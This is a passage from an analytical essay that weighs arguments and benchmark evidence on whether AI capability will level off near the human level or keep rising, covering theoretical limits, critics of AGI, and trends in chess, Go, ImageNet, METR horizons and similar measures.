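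In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, and it estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose the move. It played the move anyway because further training and search had revealed what human players had missed. Go players understood the move fairly quickly, but mathematicians expect to need much longer to understand the Riemann proof.

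### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The computer scientist Peter Denning argues that machines will never match people because much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't put it into words. According to RTVI's summary, his book *Turing's Mistake* lists five sources of such knowledge: life experience, everyday dealings with people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, professional skills, and social and historical culture. A virtuoso cellist, for example, can play beautifully but can't explain how. Denning concludes that we can't give this knowledge to a machine because we don't know how to encode it.

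One of his examples is Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to record common sense in a database of facts and rules. It collected 25 million entries in 40 years, which Denning considers far too few for expert-level intelligence. Cyc is good evidence that people can't enter everything they know by hand, but modern networks don't depend on anyone doing so. Nobody can fully explain how to recognise a face, yet networks learn to do it from labelled photographs. Go masters often can't say why a position feels strong, yet AlphaZero learned, without any description from them, to judge such positions better than they do.

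Klainerman similarly argues that published mathematics papers record finished ideas and leave out the mental pictures and false starts that led to them, so a model trained on papers has no examples of how people think of something new. This gap is real, but a model that learns from verifiable rewards can develop ways of finding proofs that need not resemble ours.

Denning also says that a robot without a human body could not know what a musician feels. Even if he is right, the human-limits claim is about ability, and a machine might play the cello superbly without feeling anything. His argument is stronger for skills such as calming a frightened patient, because machines have few records to learn from and developers have no clear test for scoring their attempts. If these obstacles are permanent, machines would remain worse than people at some things while far exceeding them at others, instead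 of levelling off near the human level at everything.

Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything developers can test conclusively, including building better AI. But only part of AI research has quick and reliable tests, so success in mathematics may carry over to the rest much more slowly.

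## Limits every intelligence faces, and faults machines share with people

Some limits apply to every mind, however it learns. They support the claim that AI will stop at human limits only if they take effect near the human level. Most take effect far above it, or restrict how fast a machine can make progress but not how well it can think.

### Questions that no program can settle

Mathematicians call a problem undecidable if no single method gives the right answer in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program called H could always do this. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that D will stop and stopping if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong either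 way, so no such program can exist. Walsh pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that more computing power doesn't help.

Like computers, people probably can't solve the halting problem. The brain is a physical system, and Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no physical system can calculate anything that an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time and memory. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs all matter. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps far more slowly.

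An intelligence subject to this limit could still far surpass ours. For example, a program can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if such a number exists, and no mathematician knows whether one does. Undecidability rules out only a single method that works for every program, so a better mathematician might still find out whether this one stops.

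A self-improving machine has to judge whether a proposed successor is any good, but it could do so without a general test for intelligence, by choosing among designs of its own and trying them on sample problems. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that intelligence is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. They relied on Rice's theorem, which says that no method can decide for every program whether its outputs for given inputs have a certain property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Fox replies that the theorem doesn't apply if intelligence also depends on speed, since a chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly seem intelligent. He leaves open whether a general test exists.

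### Costs and errors that grow exponentially

Some problems are solvable in principle but take far too long. In the travelling salesman problem, the aim is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 trips, and thirty allow more than 4 million million million million million. A computer that checked a billion billion trips a second would need about 140,000 years to check them all. In the same time, a computer a million times faster could check every trip for only 34 cities.

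Walsh uses such problems to argue that even exponential growth in computing power would leave many tasks out of reach. But computers have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of stops by ruling out most trips without checking them. Walsh accepts that AI mostly relies on shortcuts of this kind, though he adds that for some problems even a good approximation is too hard to find.

Unaided people reach their limit much sooner. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), notes that people do much worse at this puzzle when they have to find the longest route instead of the shortest. They even do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited city.

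Chaos limits prediction in a similar way, because small differences in a chaotic system such as the weather grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days and that the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, after about 20 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast to about 40 days, and measurements a million times more accurate to about 60. A superintelligence would face the same limit, so it could not foresee everything. But nobody can forecast the weather three weeks ahead by thought alone, so this limit is also above the human level. It also restricts prediction more than action. A cyclist, for example, can correct each wobble as it comes without having predicted it a minute in advance.

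### Waiting for results, and the limits of physics

A trial of whether a drug helps patients live five years longer takes at least five years. If researchers also spend a year thinking about the design and the results, a machine that did all the thinking instantly would cut the project from six years to five. The machine might run more trials side by side or find early signs that predict survival, but somebody would have to check that those signs were reliable. Waiting for results is the shared limit that does most to keep machines near the human level, because thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait. It slows discovery much more in medicine than in mathematics, but it doesn't prevent a machine from understanding the results better than we do.

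Physics sets the final bounds on computation. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough at that limit to erase around 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. Hutter cites estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. Even if each calculation erased a thousand bits, physics would allow 700 to 7,000 times as many calculations for the same power.

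Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, though. Fox cites a figure of 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second, which would reduce the possible gain to about sevenfold. But a machine can use more than the brain's 20 watts. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of 2023, matched the higher estimate while using about a million times as much power as a brain. Signals in a computer can also travel at close to the speed of light, about 3 million times as fast as the quickest nerve impulses.

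Hutter thinks physics probably rules out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense of infinite progress in a finite time. He describes two ways growth could end. If machines keep rebuilding a fixed amount of matter into better computers, growth stops when they reach the best computer that physics allows. If they keep turning more matter into computers of the same quality, growth stops when they have used all the matter they can reach. He thinks today's computers are so far from these limits that reaching them would transform the world almost as much as a true singularity.

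### Walsh's case against a runaway

Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected in 2016 that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. But he argued against the idea that a machine could redesign itself and set off exponential growth in intelligence. He thought we might have to program much of the improvement "painfully ourselves".

One of Walsh's arguments is that human intelligence is nothing special. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed how closely we are related to the apes. Walsh therefore sees no reason why machine intelligence should start to run away just as it passes ours. It is also unclear whether the tipping point would be the intelligence of the average person or of the cleverest who ever lived. Walsh grants that there may be a tipping point somewhere, but thinks that the first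 superhuman machine might fall short of it. This is a fair objection to treating the human level as the obvious trigger. It applies equally to the claim that progress will stop at human limits, since a level with no special importance is an unlikely place for progress to stop.

Another argument, which Walsh considers among his strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and objects, but people, not the networks, had made all the improvements to the learning algorithms. Walsh compares the networks to people, who can learn a particular skill quite easily but find it hard to become better learners in general.

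Recent developments have partly undermined this argument. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms that its developers use to train its language model, and AI agents now write much of the code for their successors. Walsh's distinction still matters, because an agent can write good code without being able to identify which new learning method is worth trying. But the difficulty people have in making themselves more intelligent is poor evidence about machines, because engineers can change any part of a program and measure the result, while people can't edit the connections in their brains.

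Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have limits that emerge from its complexity, and gives Dunbar's number as an example. Among primates, species with larger brains live in larger groups, and the pattern suggests that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near such a limit, but equally little reason to think that the limit is far above us. His example supports a limit far above us more than he allows, because the limit on group size rises with brain size, and developers can enlarge a machine's brain.

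His remaining arguments are that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence and that research yields diminishing returns. Either limit could slow progress without stopping it at the human level.

### Whether strengths and weaknesses could cancel out

Fox describes how machines might level out near human intelligence without meeting a hard limit. Machines are far better than people at chess, while people have long been better at perception and movement. If every activity where machines were far ahead were matched by one where people were far ahead, the two might have about the same general intelligence.

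He rejects this idea because it becomes harder to defend each time machines overtake people at something else, and because it depends on a scale of intelligence that runs from a mouse to Einstein, which he considers parochial. On a scale that included all possible minds, Einstein and the least intelligent person might be almost indistinguishable. Fox also doubts that a shortage of computing power would keep machines at our level, because better algorithms can get more intelligence out of the same hardware.

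Fox's objections show that a balance is unlikely to last, but they don't prove that machines will overtake people at everything. Machines could remain worse than us at some things for a very long time. But a machine that was far better than people at half of all activities and far worse at the rest would not be as limited as a human in any useful sense. It would do things no person can do, and if AI research were among its strengths, its weaknesses wouldn't necessarily stop it from improving.

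### An argument that human-level AI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith go much further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that mathematics makes it impossible for machines ever to have the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. Their premise is that engineering human-level intelligence requires emulating the human brain and nervous system in software. They argue that this emulation would need a mathematical model that can predict the system's behavior, and that nobody can make such a model of a complex system like the brain. They conclude that human-level AI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

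They call a system complex if its behaviour doesn't settle into stable averages and can depend on much more than its last step or two. Conversation is one of their main examples. The right reply may depend on something a friend mentioned an hour ago, or on where the two people are talking. They argue that old conversations are therefore a poor guide to new ones, and that no amount of training data would be enough. Their example is a machine that responds to an urgent cry for help with a routine question.

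They extend the argument to the singularity. They say that a self-improving machine would, in its early stages, have to persuade people to help it reach very complicated goals, and that only a machine with human-level intelligence could do that. This step looks less convincing now, because AI companies employ thousands of people to improve their models, and no machine had to persuade them.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that nobody now knows how to model the brain. They offer no proof like the one for the halting problem, which shows that assuming a solution leads to a contradiction. When they consider whether someone might invent a new kind of mathematics, they mainly answer that it would have to be a greater advance than calculus, and that physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg thought it impossible.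 Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

Rapaport also denies that AI needs a perfect model of a brain. Most AI researchers want only to simulate a system, which means producing the same results by any means, rather than emulate it, which means copying how it works inside. A self-driving car, for example, is useful if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even without a mathematical proof of safety. People also get by with very incomplete models of a complicated world, and he asks why a machine could not do the same.

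The closest Rapaport finds to a proof is the claim that any approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". He thinks this is about problems that need too much computation, like the travelling salesman problem, but it sounds more like a description of chaos. On either reading the claim is irrelevant, because a model of one person's brain might soon fail to predict that person's next sentence and still produce one that makes just as much sense.

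Modern AI has also made their premise about prediction hard to accept. Developers train neural networks without equations that predict what the finished network will output. In 2025, language models reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, without emulating a mathematician's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has strict rules and that they always expected AI to succeed in such areas. That reply would be consistent with their conclusion about general intelligence, but it would not support their claim that emulating a brain is the only way to reach it.

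### Limits that machines can relax

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the Princeton psychologist Griffiths gives a better reason to doubt that machines will end up with our limits. He argues that three constraints have shaped the human mind: a short life, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy one brain's contents to another. Machines can largely escape all three.

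People live for less than a million hours, so they have to learn from few examples. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. A machine can have far more experience. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on more than 400 billion words and pieces of words. A person talking at normal speed without a break would need over 5,000 years to say that much.

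People can't add neurons to attempt a harder problem, as a company can add chips to a computer, so they break problems into manageable parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube memorise up to a few hundred sequences of moves, work towards goals such as completing one side, and take around 50 moves. Computer searches have shown that 20 moves are always enough, but the shortest solutions have so little structure that computers store them in an enormous table. Griffiths thinks some moves by Go programs seem alien to experts for a similar reason. The program can calculate small advantages many steps ahead, so it has no intermediate goal that a person would recognise.

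We need teaching, writing and universities because we can't copy memories from one person to another. When an experienced surgeon retires, the next one still has to train for years, whereas a company can copy a trained AI model in minutes. Griffiths notes that being eaten by a tiger might not be a bad outcome for an intelligent system that could pass on what it had learned. In one day, 10,000 copies of a system could gather 27 years of experience between them.

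Today's language models can't make full use of this advantage. Their weights are fixed during use, so what one copy learns reaches the others only through notes or further training. Griffiths also describes cases where machines face the same constraints as people. Data is scarce in cosmology and particle physics, however much computing power a researcher has. Software that adapts to a new user must also learn quickly, because the user may give up on it. Machines may therefore need human-like methods for some tasks, but his argument doesn't limit them to human-level results. He expects machine intelligence to be different from ours, and it may well be superhuman.

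### How general people are

Roman Yampolskiy argues that human intelligence isn't fully general. He defines an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People don't meet this definition because computer programs can do things that people can't learn even with a lifetime of practice, such as estimating a person's age and sex from an image of the retina or recovering a password from the sound of typing. People also can't picture objects in four dimensions.

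He quotes an example from Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a random order. Every signal would still arrive, but the brain relies on neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the picture. LeCun is sure that nobody could learn to see as well as before, even if the operation were done in infancy. A program that made no assumptions about the order of its inputs would not have this difficulty.

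If people are specialists, there is little reason to expect a machine with different strengths to stop where we do. But machines are specialists too. The "no free lunch" theorem states that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. If every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, no method of guessing the next toss will be right more than half the time on average. Some methods work better than others in our world only because it has regular patterns. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI system could avoid the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but a rule for choosing is itself an algorithm, so the theorem still applies. The theorem places little practical limit on AI, since nobody needs a machine to predict random coin tosses.

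Yampolskiy also concludes that fully general AI would already be superintelligent, so progress from one to the other would take no time. This is true by his definition, but a definition can't show how quickly anyone will build such a machine. A company could create AI that matched people at everything they do and still need decades to make it general in his sense.

### Why intelligence needs mistakes

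Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (as quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). He was answering people who thought undecidable problems proved machines inferior to mathematicians. A machine that must never be wrong has to leave some questions unanswered. But mathematicians make mistakes, and Turing thought it unfair to hold machines to a higher standard.

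The halting problem shows what he meant. A careful program could run another program and wait for it to stop before reporting that it stops. It would never be wrong, but it would give no answer for most programs that run forever. A bolder one could wait an hour and, if the other program was still running, guess that it would never stop. It would always give an answer and would usually be right, but it would be wrong about a program that stopped after two hours.

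Limited time is another reason to accept mistakes. Griffiths describes rational meta-reasoning, a theory from AI research about how to decide how much to think about a problem. On this view, some human biases may be sensible ways to use a brain that has too much to do.

Suppose a quick guess takes one second and is right 80% of the time, while careful thought takes ten seconds and is right 95% of the time. In an hour, guessing gives 2,880 right answers and 720 wrong ones, and careful thought gives 342 right and 18 wrong. Guessing is much better if mistakes do no harm, and careful thought is better only if a mistake does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone who always guessed would look careless to a psychologist who tested them on one question at a time, even if guessing suited their daily life.

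If a machine could do the careful thinking in one second, it would have no reason to guess. Errors caused by too little computation should therefore become rarer on any given problem as computers improve. They wouldn't disappear, because people would give the faster machine harder problems that required shortcuts. A superintelligence might have biases for the same reason we do, but make its mistakes on questions we couldn't begin to answer.

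### Human-like errors in experiments

People judge logic partly by whether they believe the conclusion. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds convincing, although the conclusion doesn't follow. The same bad argument is easy to reject when it's about horses instead of roses. Psychologists call this a content effect. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested language models on arguments like this and on a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. The models, like people, did better when the content of a problem agreed with its logic.

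In an *n*-back memory test, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. Dongyu Gong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell as *n* rose from one to three, as it does in people, and took this as evidence of a limited working memory. Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis later tested other models and found that poor results came at least partly from misunderstanding the task or losing track of the instructions. A test designed for people may therefore measure something different in a machine.

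Vision models have had trouble keeping track of which features belong to which object, which psychologists call the binding problem. A red circle among green circles is easy to find by colour alone, but finding it among green circles and red squares requires combining colour and shape. Declan Campbell and colleagues found that models became less accurate at this harder search as the number of objects grew. People have similar difficulty when they see a picture only briefly.

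All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how well current models would do. They show that machines can make human-like errors without a human brain, but not that the errors have the same cause as people's or put a limit on ability. An AI agent that can run code could pass a 10-back test by storing the letters in a list, which people aren't allowed to do.

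### Which faults are likely to last

Whether a fault shrinks as models grow depends on its cause. A bad reasoning habit learned from human writing may persist in a larger model, though training with verifiable rewards should weaken it. Errors caused by too little computation should become rarer when the model has more time to work.

More computing power doesn't help a system that fails to use it. The two Claude agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on promising ideas early. That can be reasonable for a person with a deadline, but it was a bad decision for the agents because they had plenty of budget left.

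Making models larger doesn't enable them to learn continually, because their weights are fixed by design. Developers could let the weights change during use, but training a network on new material can damage what it learned earlier. Machines are more limited in this respect than people, who learn from their work every day and rarely lose an old skill by learning a new one. Training a new model to absorb the lessons of the last one makes learning slower and more expensive, but it doesn't set a limit on how capable later models can become.

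Developers would have to weaken a machine deliberately to give it every human limit. Yampolskiy imagines a company that announces a human-level AI, which then fails to multiply 317 by 913 or remember a phone number. The company explains that most people can't do these things either, but ordinary software has done both for decades.

Small faults can matter in long projects. If a machine has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If a second program catches nine out of ten of those mistakes in time to correct them, the chance rises to about 90%. People do the same when editors check writers' work and accountants check each other's figures. This works best when checking is easier than doing the work, as with a proof in Lean. A poor choice of research question is much harder to catch, because it may not become apparent until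 months of experiments have produced nothing useful.

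## Whether AI performance has levelled off at the human level

If machines were bound to stop near the human level, their progress should slow as they approach it. Chess, Go and image recognition allow a direct test, because in each of them machines have gone from beginner level or below to beating the best people measured.

### Crossing the human range

| Ability | Reached beginner level | Passed the best person measured | Years in between |
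|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates come from the research group AI Impacts, and some are more certain than others. In chess, a beginner has an Elo rating of around 800, and the highest rating any person had reached by 2020 was 2,882. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives ratings of about 800 for a 1957 program and 2,902 for the program Rybka in 2006. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3,558. Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year within the human range and about 47 a year above it. These rates are comparable because a given number of Elo points always means the same change in the expected odds, and they don't suggest a barrier at the top of the human range.

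The starting point is uncertain because it comes from an unsourced diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and another unsourced diagram gives a machine a rating above 1,000 in about 1950. Starting from there would lower the rate of improvement within the human range to about 34 points a year. The summary on the same page also gives 11 years of improvement since programs passed people, but its text correctly gives 14, from 2006 to 2020. Human and machine ratings come from separate lists, so the date when programs passed people could be wrong by several years. Wikipedia's *Progress in artificial intelligence* gives 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player overall.

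*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which had no ratings because they didn't play in human tournaments. It also infers when AI passed the best human players. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and in October a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one should have won more than half.

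Progress in Go was less even than in chess. Programs improved fairly gradually at first. Then, within six months, they went from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating one of the world's best players, as Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out. The jump came near the top of the human range, where the human-limits claim predicts a slowdown.

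The human range for image recognition is based on very few people. In the ImageNet test, a program gets five guesses at what a picture contains. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task without training, and their median score was 81%, an error rate of 19%. The best trained person on record had an error rate of 5.1%. A network beat the untrained median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another beat the trained person in 2015 with 4.5%. Few people practise this task seriously, so networks might have needed more than those three years to beat a real expert.

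Whether progress in image recognition slowed from 2012 to 2015 depends on the measure. The best program's accuracy rose by about 6.5 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2012 and by only 3.6 points a year over the next three years. But its error rate fell by about 26% a year in the first period and 34% a year in the second. In *Performance Trends in AI*, srconstantin (2017) first wrote that image recognition was slowing, then retracted the claim because gains in accuracy have to shrink as scores approach 100%. On a logarithmic scale of errors, improvement was roughly steady from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

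Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, so benchmark scores can't settle whether AI is "hitting the wall". He accepts that scores usually rank models in the right order. That is enough to test the strict human-limits claim, which is false if any machine is clearly better than the best person. His objection matters more for claims about how fast machines are improving, although it only partly applies to Elo ratings.

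These histories also show how people can mistake slow progress through the human range for a halt. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* found that machines usually took decades to cross that range, although some writers, including Yudkowsky, hold that it is a narrow band of possible intelligence, which machines should cross quickly. Draughts programs needed about forty years to get from a respectable amateur's level to the world's best. In StarCraft, a computer strategy game, programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, 2020). Someone who watched chess programs lose to grandmasters throughout the 1970s and 1980s might have concluded that the programs had stalled, when they were only partway through a wide range. Most of these examples are board games, though, and machines crossed the human range much faster in image recognition.

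### Recent general systems

Chess programs only play chess, so their record may not apply to systems meant to do many things. But language models' scores on the main tests have not levelled off either.

| Measure | Human comparison | Earlier best result | Recent best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | people solve every game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research mathematicians wrote the problems | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
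| METR's 50% time horizon | length of task in human working time | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, 2023) | about a working week (November 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | none | 126 (GPT-4, 2023) | 167 (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in its standard software and at 99.9% in software with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. On the standard software, which gives the score comparable with other models, the best model still trails people, but the best score six months earlier was near zero.

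FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch AI declared the test saturated. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI's advantage over experts therefore extends beyond mathematics and code to persuasion, where there is no proof to check.

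METR's time horizon is measured in the time a human expert needs, so the model itself may work much faster or slower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two figures for each model, the task lengths at which it should succeed 50% and 80% of the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

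*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 4 hours. Claude Mythos Preview fits this roughly, with METR's estimate of at least 16 hours at 50% and about 4 hours at 80%.

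Individual estimates are imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*), so a pause of a few months could be hard to see. The longer trend is much clearer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. By November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to The Information, as cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). An early-2026 forecast, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not yet come.

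A long time horizon still can't show that a model is better than people. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so it can only use tasks that people can do. A problem that nobody had solved in 167 years would have no obvious place on this scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index only compares AI models with one another, so it has no human level at which scores would stop rising. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, based partly on Anthropic's own version of the index, which shows a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% interval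 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval captures only some of the uncertainty. METR warned that the index measures easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the gains, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. Only Anthropic's unreleased models rule that reading out. The dispute, however, is about whether progress has sped up, and even on the sceptical reading it continues at the old rate.

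### Plateaus that come from the test

A score can stop rising because it has reached the test's maximum. ARC-AGI-3 sets 100% at human performance, so even a vastly superhuman model could score no higher. The scores alone would make it look as if AI had stopped improving at the human level.

METR's horizons nearly created the same illusion. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the organisation's expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and by May METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable. A chart that ended there could have been mistaken for a plateau at about two working days. The next update, published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks, and the trend continued.

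Answer keys written by people create another false ceiling. Suppose people labelled a thousand pictures and got 50 wrong. A program that identified every picture correctly would score 95%, because it would disagree with those 50 labels, while one that repeated all the labellers' mistakes would score 100%. Such a test can't measure improvement beyond the accuracy of the people who wrote the answers. AI Impacts noted that progress on ImageNet slowed after 2015. The slowdown could be real, but people supplied ImageNet's labels too, so wrong labels could account for some of it.

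The questions can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software bugs, then runs tests on the repaired code. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject some correct solutions. These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a flawless programmer could score as low as 84%. In mathematics, a correct solution gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

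Sometimes the human score is wrong instead. On ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles, researchers reported in 2023 that people scored 91%, far above the best models. According to Wikipedia, later work found that the grids people drew were correct only 73% of the time, while models available in 2025 scored above 77%.

### When high scores mean too little

Success on checkable tasks can also overstate what a model can do more generally. Coding tests mark some correct work as wrong, but they also accept work that maintainers would not use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests because of poor quality or broken conventions. If that proportion held for a model that scored 80%, only 40% of its solutions would be good enough to merge.

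Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although the tasks behind it are software engineering. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the chart's trend with data from inside AI companies. He estimates that the real task horizon at an 80% success rate is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

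Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might need as little as a tenth as long. Even with the full factor of ten removed, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too high. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters' charts implied. If he is right, anyone who uses those charts to predict when AI research will be automated will expect it too early.

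AI performance has grown more slowly than forecast, but it has kept growing. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' rate of success without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Employees may have given better models harder work, in which case these figures understate the improvement.

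### An uneven profile

The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but only 35% of jobs launching one and 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that they completed 69% of communication tasks between August and October, but 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure. Because the rates vary this much, a manager deciding whether to hand over a job needs the rate for that type of job more than the overall average.

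METR's November update tested models' judgement directly. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI is still remarkably bad at writing, and his *AI #196* lists new proofs alongside poor prose. His *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. These are one commentator's impressions, but they agree with METR's results.

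People still lead in several other areas. They learn permanently from a day's work, which models with fixed weights can't do. They are better at most physical work in unfamiliar places, where LeCun's example of an untrained eight-year-old still holds. They are also better at long projects without a checkable result, such as the research papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to write well.

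There is no single human level at which AI could stop. Machines became champions at draughts in 1994 and at shogi in 2017, but they have yet to match an ordinary child at handling unfamiliar objects. People also differ within a single field. A 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. A machine that levelled off halfway between them would still outperform some of the researchers.

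Machines have already passed the best humans at chess and Go, so the claim that AI will stop at human limits can now apply only to abilities where people still lead. It could still matter a great deal. If models stayed worse than people at choosing research questions and recognising useful results, people would remain a bottleneck in AI research however good the models became at proofs and code.

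## What observations would tell the hypotheses apart

AI progress could run away, continue at a steady exponential rate, level off far above human ability, or level off near it. All four hypotheses allow for years of fast progress, so the record so far fits most of them. They differ more in their predictions about the self-improvement loop and about work that no program can score.

| Hypothesis | Growth rate of ability | Generation time (one trip round the loop) | AI-attributable speed-up | Tasks without verifiable rewards |
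|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway growth | Keeps rising, even with compute and staff fixed | Keeps getting shorter, or each round achieves more | Keeps growing | AI passes experts, at least where AI research needs it |
| Steady exponential growth | Stays the same | Settles at a minimum | Grows, then holds steady | AI improves steadily and eventually passes experts |
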